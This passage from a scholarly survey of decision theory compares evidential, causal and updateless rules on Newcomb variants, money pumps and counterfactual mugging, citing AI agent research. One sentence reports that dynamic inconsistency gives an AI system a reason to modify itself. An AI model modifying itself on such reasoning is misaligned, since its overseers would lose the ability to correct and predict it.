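For the action-evidential agent, skipping the doctor is not evidence of anything, since infected and healthy agents are equally likely to do it. The probability of falling ill at once is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the probability of meeting a kitten is 0.6. If the agent meets the kitten and leaves it alone, its credence in infection will be only 1/21. Skipping the doctor is then worth

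0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−10/21) ≈ −4.29,

so the agent sees the doctor.

The policy-evidential agent conditions on its whole policy from the start. Everitt and colleagues need every history to contain two acts, so they give an idle second act to an agent that has already fallen ill. This act has two options, each with probability 0.5. Given that the agent skips the doctor, it can follow the rest of its policy in three ways.

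| What happens | Probability |
|---|---|
| Infected, falls ill at once, performs the prescribed idle act | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.20 |
| Infected, meets the kitten, leaves it alone | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02 |
| Healthy, meets the kitten, leaves it alone | 0.5 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.40 |

These add up to 0.62, so the probability of falling ill at once is 0.20/0.62 = 10/31. (One line of the paper's appendix misprints this as 20/31.) Skipping the doctor is now worth

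(10/31) × (−10) + (21/31) × (−10/21) ≈ −3.55,

so the policy-evidential agent stays away from the doctor.

Everitt and colleagues explain that this agent takes its readiness to leave kittens alone as evidence that it is healthy. But the result also depends on the idle act. If a sick agent had only one available act, the first row would be 0.40 instead of 0.20, and skipping the doctor would be worth about −5.12. The policy-evidential agent would then see the doctor too. The formula conditions on the agent's acts agreeing with its policy, and an agent that falls ill at once never shows what it would have done with a kitten. An agent that conditioned directly on its disposition not to pet would have a credence of 0.2 in infection and would value skipping the doctor at −2. That calculation supports the paper's explanation, but it differs from the formula's.

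A policy-evidential agent might seem able to make rain less likely by planning to do something improbable if it rains. Everitt and colleagues reply that most such plans are time-inconsistent, since the improbable act would usually not be the best one once it rained. The idle act also weakens this claim, because an idle act is as good as any other. If one of the two idle options had probability 0.1, a plan to choose it after falling ill would be time-consistent and would raise the value of skipping the doctor to about −1.3.

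The accompanying code by Leike and Everitt calculates the causal values, which the paper doesn't. Seeing the doctor is worth −4, petting without seeing the doctor −4.4, and doing neither −5. The causal agent therefore sees the doctor.

### Why there is only one causal version

CDT might be expected to divide in the same way, with one version intervening on the next act and another on all future acts. Everitt and colleagues prove that both versions give the next percept the same probability. Intervening on every future act deletes the factor for each act, which leaves

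Σ P(s | h) · P(e₁ | s, h, a₁) · P(e₂ | s, h, a₁, e₁, a₂) · …

as the probability of a whole series of percepts, where the sum runs over the hidden states. To find the probability of e₁ alone, one adds up the probabilities of all the ways the series could continue. The probabilities of the last percept sum to 1 whatever came before, so its factor disappears. The factor before it then disappears in the same way, and so on until only Σ P(s | h) · P(e₁ | s, h, a₁) remains. This is the formula for intervening on the next act alone. A later act could bear on the next percept only as evidence, and intervening removes that evidence.

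The proof covers only the next percept, but the value of a policy also depends on later ones. When the recursive formula reaches the second step, the first act is already part of the history and counts as evidence. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem chooses its boxes at the first step but opens them at the second. At the second step, its credence in a full box is 0.99 if it took one box and 0.01 if it took both. Evaluated backwards from the second step, the sequential causal formula gives $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, so the agent takes one. Intervening on both acts together would give the usual $500,000 and $501,000.

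No causal theorist would accept a short delay before opening the boxes as a reason to take only one. The fault is in how the formula extends CDT over time. It doesn't appear in the paper's own examples, because the first act in each gives no evidence about the hidden state. An agent could avoid the fault by intervening on its whole plan, but it would then plan with credences it won't have once it has acted.

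### Committing and looking

In Newcomb with precommitment, the agent can pay $300,000 to sign a contract that makes it pay a further $2,000 if it takes both boxes. It signs before the prediction, and in the formal model signing guarantees that the opaque box is full.

| Policy | Both evidential theories | Causal theory |
|---|---|---|
| Sign, take one box | $700,000 | $700,000 |
| Sign, take both | $699,000 | $699,000 |
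| Refuse, take one box | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Refuse, take both | $11,000 | $501,000 |

The evidential agents refuse the contract because they expect to take one box anyway. The causal agent signs because the contract causes the box to be full and gives the agent a reason to leave the thousand. When it calculates the value of refusing, it assumes an even chance of a full box, although it knows that it would take both boxes. If its model reflected this, refusing would be worth $11,000, and the agent would pay up to $989,000 for the contract instead of $499,000.

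In Newcomb with looking, the agent can look inside the opaque box before choosing.

| Policy | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, take one box | $500,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Look, take both | $501,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |
| Don't look, take one box | $990,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Don't look, take both | $11,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |

Two further policies make the choice depend on what the agent sees, and both are worth $500,500 under every theory. The policy-evidential agent would be equally happy to look and then take one box, but it can't rely on doing so, because once it saw the million, it would prefer $1,001,000 to $1,000,000. Both evidential agents therefore refuse to look. The action-evidential agent would give up as much as $489,000 to keep the box closed, and the policy-evidential agent as much as $979,000.

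In *Escaping the Cycle*, Gallow regards this kind of behaviour as a reason to reject EDT. In Gallow's example, an agent chooses one of two boxes for an orphan called Oliver. One box always contains $10 more than the other. If a predictor expected the agent to take the poorer box, that box holds $100 and the richer one $110. Otherwise the poorer box is empty and the richer one holds $10. The predictions are 90% reliable, so the expected payoff is $90 conditional on taking the poorer box and $20 conditional on taking the richer one. Oliver can see inside both boxes and wants to say what they contain. The agent knows that it would take the richer box if he told it, so it would let the organisers take $60 from Oliver to keep him quiet. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz (2023) notes in *The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism* that CDT can also forbid an agent to look at free evidence, if looking is itself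 evidence about something it doesn't influence.

The choices of the three agents in the sequential problems are as follows.

| Problem | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precommitment | refuse, one box | refuse, one box | sign, one box |
| Looking | don't look, one box | don't look, one box | indifferent, both boxes |
| Toxoplasmosis | doctor, wouldn't pet | no doctor, wouldn't pet | doctor, would pet |

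Everitt and colleagues again judge a theory by whether the agent wins. By this standard, the agent should refuse the contract, be indifferent to looking, take one box in both Newcomb problems, see the doctor and be willing to pet the kitten. No theory gets all of these cases right, so they conclude that neither EDT nor CDT is the final answer.

Most of these failures come from the original rules. The causal agent needs a contract because CDT takes both boxes, and the evidential agents avoid kittens for the same reason as in the single decision. Skipping the doctor, however, results only from extending the rules to whole policies. The refusal to look also arises only in a sequence, because the agent avoids information that would make it abandon its present plan.

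### Sequences that lose money

One way to criticise a decision theory is to find a series of choices in which its followers are certain to lose money they could have kept. Ahmed argues in *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective* that CDT is vulnerable to this criticism because a CDT agent ignores the evidence an act provides until after performing it, then uses that evidence in later decisions.

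In *An argument against causal decision theory*, Spencer gives an example based on Ahmed's work. An agent can take an opaque box alone or take it together with $10. The opaque box contains $50 if a predictor expected her to take it alone, and a debt of $50 if the predictor expected her to take both. Before looking inside, she must bet on whether the prediction was right. If she bets that it was right, she wins $25 or loses $75, and if she bets that it was wrong, she wins $75 or loses $25.

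| | Box contains $50 | Box contains a $50 debt |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box, bet "right" | $75 | −$125 |
| Opaque box, bet "wrong" | $25 | $25 |
| Both, bet "right" | −$15 | −$15 |
| Both, bet "wrong" | $135 | −$65 |

The predictor is 90% accurate, so whichever boxes she takes, she will then bet that the prediction was right. Knowing this, she values taking both boxes at −$15. If she considers the $50 and the debt equally likely, she values taking only the opaque box at 0.5 × 75 − 0.5 × 125 = −$25. CDT therefore tells her to take both, and she is certain to lose $15, although another sequence of choices would have guaranteed her a gain of $25. If she conditioned on her first choice, she would value taking only the opaque box at 0.9 × 75 − 0.1 × 125 = $55, and she would do so.

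Spencer sees nothing irrational in this loss. He compares the agent's earlier and later selves to the players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both would do better if neither defected. The earlier self gains $10 by taking both boxes no matter how the later self bets, and the later self does better by betting on the prediction no matter what the earlier self took. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, which discusses an insurance version of Newcomb's problem, similarly holds that an agent should treat her future acts like those of another agent, since she controls only her present act.

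An agent who follows the sequential causal formula avoids the loss. She receives all her money after the second choice, when her first choice already counts as evidence, so the formula values the opaque box at $55. But she avoids the loss only by acting on evidence that CDT is supposed to ignore, which is also why the formula recommended one-boxing when she had to wait to open the boxes.

In *A dutch book against CDT?*, Schwarz questions the agent's credences instead. He discusses one of Ahmed's own examples, in which pressing a button costs $1 if a predictor expected the agent to press it and pays $1 otherwise. She can then bet on whether the prediction was right, winning $0.50 if it was and losing $1.50 if it wasn't. Pressing and betting loses $0.50 for certain. If q is her credence that the predictor expected her to press, not pressing and betting is worth 0.5 − 2q dollars, so pressing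 and betting looks better when q is above 0.5.

Schwarz replies that q should change as the agent makes up her mind. Once she settles on not pressing, q is close to 0 and she expects to gain about $0.50. If she settles on pressing, q is close to 1 and she sees no better option, so both decisions appear stable. Schwarz thinks CDT should recommend the better of the two. This also works for Spencer's example, where an agent who has settled on the opaque box alone is 90% confident that it contains $50. A causal theorist who permits every stable decision has a weaker defence, though Schwarz doubts that pressing is stable. If the agent settled on pressing but then refrained, she might think the prediction wrong and decline the bet, leaving her with $0 instead of −$0.50.

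Another of Gallow's examples doesn't depend on the agent's starting credences. The agent picks one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to exchange A for B, B for C, or C for A. In a simplified version, a perfect predictor has left nothing in the box she will end up with, $100 in the next box in the cycle and a bill for $100 in the one after that. If x is her credence that she will keep her first box, keeping it is worth 100x − 100 dollars and exchanging it is worth 100x − 60. Exchanging is worth $40 more whatever x is, so CDT tells her to exchange, and she pays $60 for an empty box. Schwarz, in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, agrees that she has to pay if the predictor can foresee how she resolves her indecision, and he finds the case worrying.

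Gallow defends such losses as a tragedy of the commons within one person, in which a series of rational choices leads to a predictably bad result because the agent can't bind herself. But the loss doesn't depend on the first choice, since someone who found herself holding box A would also pay the $60. People who exchange their box lose $60 and people who keep it lose nothing, yet each person who exchanged would have received the $100 bill if she had kept her box. A causal theorist who accepts two-boxing can accept this loss for the same reason.

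### Paying to avoid one's own choice

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe an offer that a buyer could decline at no cost. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Her predictions are 75% accurate, so whichever box he buys contains the money with probability 0.25, and his expected payoff is 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. A buyer who follows EDT therefore buys nothing.

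Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be the buyer's credences that the seller predicted no purchase, the first box and the second box. The first box contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one is 0.5 or more. Under CDT, the expected gain from buying that box is at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so he should buy. As soon as he has paid, he regrets it, because his purchase is evidence that the box is empty.

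To turn this into a certain loss, Oesterheld and Conitzer add an earlier choice. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, the buyer can pay $0.20 to cancel the offer. He knows he will follow CDT on Tuesday, and on Monday he treats his Tuesday choice like any other event he can predict. Since he expects to lose $0.25 on Tuesday, he pays the $0.20. He could have kept all his money by not paying on Monday and not buying a box on Tuesday.

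The certain loss depends on how one extends CDT over time. Under Everitt and colleagues' formula, the buyer planning on Monday would treat his Tuesday purchase as an intervention. He would then value staying in at $0.50 or more, so he would refuse to pay the $0.20. But he would still buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so the extension removes the certain loss but not the expected one. Oesterheld and Conitzer also attribute the problem to Tuesday's choice. Even an evidential agent would pay on Monday if she knew she would follow CDT the next day.

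The seller doesn't need much skill at prediction, which answers a causal theorist who objects that nobody can predict a rational buyer well enough. If she is right 55% of the time and puts $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3, CDT still assigns buying one of them an expected gain of at least $0.05, while the buyer loses about $0.055 on average. The buyer could defend himself by tossing a coin that she can't predict, but CDT never strictly prefers this to buying the better box. The seller could also watch for coin tosses and empty the boxes if she sees one. Schwarz's appeal to stable decisions doesn't help either, because none of the three options is stable. If the buyer is confident that he will buy one box, the other looks better, and if he is confident that he will buy neither, both look attractive.

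Causal theorists could also defend the Monday payment by arguing that an agent's perspective may change with time. They already say that someone should pay to commit to one-boxing before a brain scan but take both boxes after it, because the scan ends her influence on the prediction. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept this defence for Newcomb's problem, but observe that no such event separates Monday from Tuesday, since the seller made her prediction on Sunday. The buyer's perspective changes only because CDT treats a present choice differently from a future one.

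Spencer reaches a similar verdict about a different case. An agent can enter a room and receive $35, or enter another room that contains an envelope with $40 and two boxes that together hold $100. A predictor who wants to frustrate her has probably put the whole $100 in the box she won't take. The causal values of the two boxes add up to $100, so at least one is worth $50 or more, and in the second room CDT tells her to take a box instead of the envelope. She expects to get almost nothing if she enters that room, so she chooses the room with $35.

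The comparison with a prisoner's dilemma doesn't excuse this choice. If she considers the boxes equally likely to hold the $100, her earlier and later selves both value each box at $50 and the envelope at $40, so both think every option in the second room is better than $35. Spencer concludes that her choice of room is a sensible precaution against her disposition to take a box, and that the mistake is to have that disposition. He therefore blames CDT's rule for the single decision, though he doesn't think every exploitable agent is irrational.

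Evidential theorists face such conflicts too. If both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, EDT recommends paying to commit to one-boxing before seeing the contents, but taking both boxes afterwards. In *Evidence, Causality, and Sequential Choice*, Rothfus uses an example by Skyrms to argue that evidential theorists fare little better than causal theorists. A later article with the same title (2024) generalises the point: under the epistemic assumptions behind these charges, every decision theory that satisfies a certain pair of attractive postulates is dynamically inconsistent.

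One remedy is for the agent to follow the policy she would have committed to at the start. The buyer would then not pay to cancel on Monday, because refusing both offers is certainly better than paying $0.20. But the seller has already made her prediction by Monday, so buying a box still looks profitable, and the buyer would lose $0.25 on average on Tuesday. As Oesterheld and Conitzer point out, the remedy makes no difference if he faces only the Tuesday offer, since he has no earlier choice from which to evaluate a policy. It can also make an irrelevant choice important. Suppose someone decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, has her brain scanned on Friday and faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. Under the remedy, she should take one box, because a policy chosen on Thursday can still influence the scan. Without the peppermint, her first choice would come after the scan, and she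 should take both boxes.

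## Choosing a policy before the evidence arrives

An agent who follows the policy she would have committed to at the start may have to act against what now looks best to her. Decision theorists call an agent updateless if she chooses the policy that looks best before she observes anything and doesn't re-evaluate it after learning more.

### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

In Transparent Newcomb, a variant that goes back to Gibbard and Harper, the agent can see into both boxes before she chooses. The small box contains $1,000. The large box contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected her to take only that box upon seeing it full, and otherwise nothing. The predictor is right 99% of the time.

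If she sees the million, she should take both boxes under either EDT or CDT, since $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. Her act is no longer evidence about the contents, because she already knows them. If she sees that the large box is empty, taking both is again better by $1,000.

The policies look different before she sees anything. She has two possible observations and two acts for each, so there are four.

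| If the large box is full | If it is empty | Value before looking |
|---|---|---|
| take both | take both | 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000 |
| take both | take one | 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 0 = $10,010 |
| take one | take one | 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = $990,000 |
| take one | take both | 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $990,010 |

Followers of either theory have the first policy. Before the prediction, they would pay up to $979,010 to bind themselves to the last one.

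### A node for the decision rule

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (Matt MacDermott, Tom Everitt and Francesco Belardinelli) represents the choice of a policy by adding nodes to a causal graph. Each ordinary variable gets an extra parent, called its mechanism, which determines how the variable responds to its other parents. The mechanism of the agent's act D is her decision rule, written D̃, which specifies what she does for each possible observation. In Transparent Newcomb, the rule influences the act, and it also influences the prediction because the predictor has some way of detecting the rule. The prediction influences the act because the agent sees the contents of the box.

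In an updateful theory, the agent evaluates her act, conditional on what she has observed (Obs). In an updateless theory, she evaluates her rule without conditioning on the observation. Either kind can be evidential, causal or functional, which gives six theories. A functional theory uses interventions in a graph whose arrows include logical connections, such as the one between two copies of a program. In the last column of the table, the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that runs the same program.

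| Theory | Value of an option | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb, box full | Dilemma with a twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | E(U ∣ D, Obs) | one box | both | cooperate |
| CDT | E(U ∣ do(D), Obs) | both | both | defect |
| Updateful FDT | E(U ∣ do(D), Obs), logical graph | one box | both | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | E(U ∣ D̃) | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | E(U ∣ do(D̃)) | one box | one box | defect |
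| FDT | E(U ∣ do(D̃)), logical graph | one box | one box | cooperate |

In Transparent Newcomb, an agent following any updateful theory takes both boxes and an agent following any updateless theory takes one, whether or not the graph contains logical connections.

### Two changes that have to go together

Updateless CDT differs from CDT in that it evaluates a rule and ignores the observation. Neither change is enough alone. The next table gives the causal values for an agent who has just seen that the large box is full. "Take one" is the rule of taking one box if the large box is full and both if it is empty, and q is her credence, before looking, that the large box is full.

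| | Take one | Take both |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the act, condition on the full box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Evaluate the rule, condition on the full box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Evaluate the act, ignore the observation | $1,000,000q | $1,000,000q + $1,000 |
| Evaluate the rule, ignore the observation | $990,010 | $11,000 |

In the second row, the rule influences the prediction, but she already knows that the box is full, so this influence no longer matters. MacDermott and colleagues find it hard to construct a reasonable problem in which an agent who conditions on her observation would choose differently if she evaluated her rule. The policy-evidential agent of Everitt, Leike and Hutter has this limitation, so it refuses to look into the box.

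In the third row, she sets the act from outside, and this can't influence the prediction. An evidential agent who ignored the observation might take one box, since people who do usually find the million. But she would also take one box when it was empty, which lowers the value of her policy from $990,010 to $990,000.

Intervening on a rule differs from intervening on a list of acts, one for each observation, even though the rule looks much like the list. Everitt, Leike and Hutter proved that intervening on all future acts gives the next percept the same probability as intervening on the next act alone. Intervening on the acts cuts the arrows from the rule to the acts. The predictor still detects the old rule, so the box is full with the same probability q whatever list she considers, and a list that takes both boxes on seeing the million is better by $1,000q. Intervening on the rule leaves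 its arrows to the act and the prediction in place, so q changes to 0.99 or 0.01, depending on the rule.

The causal answer therefore depends on the arrow from the rule to the prediction, and the modeller needs a reason to draw it. Sjölander's *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* draws an arrow from the agent's decision theory to the prediction, which needs the same justification. If common causes such as age, sex and education explained the whole correlation between rule and prediction, changing the rule would not change the prediction, and updateless CDT would take both boxes. Updateless EDT would still take one, because it needs only the correlation. An experimenter could test whether the arrow belongs in the graph by randomly assigning rules, rather than acts, to similar agents, as MacDermott and colleagues suggest.

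An agent can also choose a policy that randomises. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes a learning agent that faces Newcomb's original problem and takes one box with probability p. A predictor of accuracy α reads this policy and predicts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + 1 − α. If the large prize is L and the small one s, the expected payoff is

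L · [p(2α − 1) + 1 − α] + s · (1 − p).

This is highest at p = 1 if α is above (1 + s/L)/2, which is Lewis's threshold again, and at p = 0 if α is below it. The threshold in the experiment was 0.55, so the small prize must have been a tenth of the large one. The agent, which knew the payoffs, consistently found the best policy.

### Predictions that the agent can falsify

In some versions of Transparent Newcomb, the predictor fills the large box if it expects the agent to take only that box, whether she sees it full or empty. She sees whether the box is full before she chooses, so she may be able to make the prediction false. The table shows what a predictor that never errs would have to do in each version.

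| Policy | Predictor foresees the act | Predictor foresees her response to a full box |
|---|---|---|
| Always take one | full | full |
| Always take both | empty | empty |
| Take one if full, both if empty | full or empty | full |
| Take both if full, one if empty | impossible | empty |

An agent with the last policy takes both boxes if the large one is full and only one box if it is empty, so any prediction of her act is wrong and the story has no consistent model for her. Allowing the predictor a few errors doesn't remove the inconsistency. With 99% accuracy, the large box should be full in 99% of the cases in which she takes one box, but she takes one box only when it is empty. For an agent with the third policy, either prediction would come true, so the story doesn't determine what she sees.

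MacDermott and colleagues attribute the trouble to a cycle in the graph, where the prediction depends on the act and the act depends on the prediction the agent has seen. They make the prediction depend on the agent's rule instead. A modeller can then combine any probabilities for the prediction given the rule with any probabilities for the act given the prediction, without creating a cycle. For example, the predictor can predict how the agent would respond to a full box. The contrarian agent in the last row would take both boxes if the large one were full, so the predictor leaves it empty, and she takes only that box and gets nothing. Her policy is foolish, but it no longer makes the story contradictory.

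Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, keeps the prediction of the act but excludes contrarian agents. He also assumes that the predictor is stingy and leaves the box empty whenever a prediction of one box and a prediction of two would each come true. The two repairs produce different decision problems. Under Meacham's rules, an agent who would take one box if it were full and both if it were empty finds an empty box. Only an agent who would take one box whatever she saw gets the million. If the predictor instead foresees the response to a full box, both agents get the million.

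### From keeping promises to updateless choice

The idea of judging a course of action as a whole is older than these graphs. Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, introduces it with a story about two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. The first farmer needs the second's help, and can get it only by sincerely assuring him that he will help in return. But the first farmer is about to retire to Florida, so once he has been helped, returning the help would only leave him worse off. If he expects to decide by consequences alone, he can't give the assurance sincerely, and both men harvest alone. Gauthier concludes that it is rational for the first farmer to help in return, because doing so is part of the best course of action he could have chosen. By the same reasoning, Gauthier would drink the toxin in Kavka's puzzle.

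Gauthier stops short of updateless choice. He thinks one should keep an assurance only if keeping it still leaves one better off than never having given it. Suppose mutual help is worth 8 to the first farmer with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise, while getting no help is worth 5. An unconditional assurance is worth 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 in advance. An assurance conditional on good luck would not persuade the neighbour, who would expect 0.8 × 10 = 8 from accepting it and can get 9 by refusing. But if luck turns out bad, keeping the unconditional assurance leaves the farmer with 0 instead of 5, so Gauthier tells him to break it. The farmer knows this beforehand, so he can't sincerely give the assurance, whereas an updateless farmer would give it and keep it.

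In earlier work, Gauthier had held that later deliberation should defer to earlier deliberation. He gave this up because it would require an agent to carry out a threat even when she could see that doing so would be disastrous for her. He still allows her to accept a loss in one case if the general policy leaves her better off overall. Parfit (2001) thinks even this allows too much. In his example, somebody threatens to blow the agent up unless she hands over a coconut. Her disposition to ignore threats once saved her life, so it has benefited her on balance, and Gauthier's view therefore tells her to keep the coconut and die.

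Meacham arrives at policy choice by rejecting an excuse for standard decision theory. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne had argued that if agents come to grief only because they can't bind themselves, the fault doesn't lie with the theory they follow. Meacham replies that an agent who can bind herself has extra options and so faces a different problem. Her success there doesn't excuse the theory's failure in the original problem, especially since another rule would succeed in it. That rule, which he calls cohesive decision theory, gives each strategy S the value

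CoEU(S) = Σ ic(w : S) · iu(w),

where the sum runs over possible worlds w, and ic and iu are the agent's initial credences and utilities. A strategy assigns an act to every decision problem she might face, and she performs the act that the best strategy assigns to her present one. She needs no willpower or earlier resolution. Her evidence still matters, because a strategy can prescribe different acts for different evidence. The term ic(w : S) can be a conditional credence or a causal one, so the theory has an evidential and a causal version.

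The evidential version improves on EDT even in a case where CDT already does well. In an example by Arntzenius, the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten baseball games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win it. Whatever she hears, an agent who follows EDT bets on the Red Sox, because she would then win $2 rather than $1, or lose $1 rather than $2. She expects to lose $7 over the series. An agent who follows CDT ignores the announcements, bets on the Yankees and expects to gain $7, as does an evidential agent who chooses her strategy before hearing any announcements.

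The causal version helps only if the strategy can influence the prediction. Someone who chooses causally can't influence a prediction made before she was born, so she takes both boxes however early she imagines choosing. Soares and Fallenstein give a similar blackmail example. A researcher can release a computer virus that will cost him and a wealthy AI system $150 million each unless the system pays him $100 million. He releases it only if he is confident that the system will pay. A system that uses CDT pays once the virus is out, so he releases it, whereas a system with a policy of refusing never faces the threat. But if he bases his prediction on a copy of the system's original program, the system can't causally influence that prediction now, so it pays even if it uses updateless CDT.

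*Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009), a post on the forum LessWrong, treats the agent as a computer program that receives an input, consisting of everything it remembers and senses, and must return an output. The world is another program, which contains and runs the agent's program. The agent may be unsure which world-program it is in, so it assigns weights to the possible ones and picks the output with the best weighted result. When an input arrives, the agent keeps the same weights rather than setting some to zero and rescaling the others, as Bayesian updating would.

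Dai shows that such an agent can still learn. An urn contains five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent must state the probability that the next ball is red, and a logarithmic rule scores its answer. To maximise its average score over all possible orders of the balls, it should state the proportion of the remaining balls that are red, as a Bayesian would. Its answer after one red ball affects its score only in the orders that begin with a red ball, so it can ignore the other orders when choosing that answer, even though it hasn't updated. Updating and policy choice can lead to different answers when the agent's answer to one input also affects what happens in worlds where it receives another.

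Dai's first version chose an output only for the input that had arrived. This can go wrong if the best output for one input depends on the output for another. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the formula for a revised version, which assigns every possible mapping f from inputs to outputs the value

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E),

where M(f, E) is the probability that the world-programs run in the way E describes if the agent implements f. The agent finds the best mapping before it receives any input, then looks up its output.

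Soares and Fallenstein argue that an agent who chooses policies does at least as well as one who conditions on her observations. The policy-choosing agent can always adopt the policy of acting as the conditioning agent would, but the reverse isn't always possible. The argument is sound if we measure success from before the observation, but a critic of updateless choice would reject that measure.

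### Counterfactual mugging

According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, Vladimir Nesov introduced the clearest example of this disagreement in March 2009, five months before Dai's post. In Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*, Omega is an honest being who can predict what the agent will do. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks her for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives her $10,000, but only if she would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega is asking for the $100.

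Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950,

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Omega needn't be a perfect predictor. If its predictions have accuracy a, paying is the better policy whenever 5,000(2a − 1) exceeds 50, which means whenever a is above 0.505. Once the agent knows that the coin landed tails, though, paying can't bring her the $10,000 and isn't evidence that she will get it. EDT and CDT therefore both refuse, although an agent who followed either would have agreed to pay if someone had asked her before the toss. The wiki article *Updateless Decision Theory* counts this as dynamic inconsistency and adds that it gives an AI system a reason to modify itself, which is risky.

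The obvious objection to paying is that the agent knowingly takes a loss. Critics deny that the updateless agent's choice is rational even in Transparent Newcomb, where she usually leaves with a million dollars. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, holds that the rational choice is to take both boxes, although nearly everyone who takes only one ends up richer. The agent who pays Omega doesn't even end up richer, because she hands over $100 and nothing else in the actual world changes.

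One reply is that she would have wanted to bind herself to paying. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, similarly defends refusing to condition on observations as a virtue in an agent who needs to give reliable assurances. She can accept that these points explain why her earlier self would want her to pay, and still ask why she should pay now. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* suggests that she is cooperating with her past self, and that this consideration is separate from decision theory. This makes the same acts look less absurd, but accepting it means conceding much of the objection, because paying is no longer defended as the best way to get what she now wants.

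Others deny that she takes a loss. *Another attempt to explain UDT* argues that her decision affects both the world where the coin landed heads and the one where it landed tails, and that the two have equal weight, so paying wins more overall. This follows from Dai's formalism, in which the utility function covers every world-program and learning which one is actual doesn't change the weights. But the argument answers the objection only for an agent who still cares about a world she knows is not hers. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai admits that the form of the utility function assumes away indexical values, which refer to the agent's own place in the world. Humans seem to have such values, and Dai is no longer sure that the theory is on the right track.

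*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares counterfactual mugging to a card game about keeping secrets. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his credence p that it is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If her card is low, showing it costs her nothing, while hiding it leaves Bob's credence at 0.5 and costs her $0.25. But if Bob can work out that she shows low cards, he will know that any card she hides is high, which costs her $1. Showing low cards therefore costs her $0.50 on average, while never showing any card costs $0.25. Alice must accept an avoidable loss when her card is low in order to keep her secret when it is high.

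The comparison makes the loss look more familiar, since people often withhold harmless facts so that their silence won't incriminate them later. But they expect to need that silence again. If Alice plays only once and already holds the low card, hiding it is open to the same objection as paying Omega.

Meacham considers the objection that an agent should do what is reasonable by her current credences, not her initial ones. He replies that the objection begs the question if "reasonable" means what standard decision theory prescribes, and that if it means what cohesive decision theory prescribes, an agent who follows that theory is already doing what is reasonable. He thinks the right rule is whichever one gives the intuitively correct prescriptions. By this test, counterfactual mugging counts against his evidential version of cohesive decision theory for anyone who finds it obvious that the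 agent should refuse to pay.

### A prior standpoint and a list of policies

An updateless agent needs a standpoint from which to evaluate her policies, and the problem description may not supply one. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* asks where the two 0.5s in the calculation come from. Omega says the coin was fair, but the agent learns of the offer only after the toss, when her credence in tails is already 1. If her standpoint gives heads a probability h, she should pay when 10,000h > 100(1 − h), which means h > 1/101. If her standpoint already includes the result, h is 0 and she refuses. Similarly, Meacham notes that an agent whose initial credences already settle the contents of the transparent boxes takes both, even if she can bind herself.

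Using the first credences the agent ever had seems arbitrary to Meacham. He finds it more attractive to use the credences she ought to have with no evidence, and mentions those of an ideal person in her situation as another possibility. If she is unsure what her initial credences were, she can average over the candidates, weighting each by how probable she now thinks it is. These proposals don't cover the case where Omega uses a digit of π instead of a coin. She would then have to choose from a standpoint where she had not yet worked out the digit. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai says it is unclear how to make the most obvious version of this idea work.

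The agent also needs a complete list of policies. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that they have to assume a given set of observations as well as a given set of acts. With *a* acts available after each of *n* possible observations, there are *aⁿ* policies, so three acts and ten observations give 59,049. Completeness is a bigger difficulty than size. *Embedded Agency* points out that updateless choice makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation. If the agent meets something she had never conceived of, her policy doesn't specify an act.

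Finally, evaluating a policy in this way assumes that the agent will carry it out. Meacham describes an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of a bar but believes she will probably drink if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so cohesive decision theory recommends going. Under the time consistency that Everitt, Leike and Hutter require, she would stay home because she can't rely on herself to refuse a drink.

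## Copies of the agent and logical dependence

An updateless causal agent takes one box only if its rule influences the prediction. But two machines can also act alike because they run the same program, even though neither influences the other. The standard example is a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of one program.

### Playing against a copy

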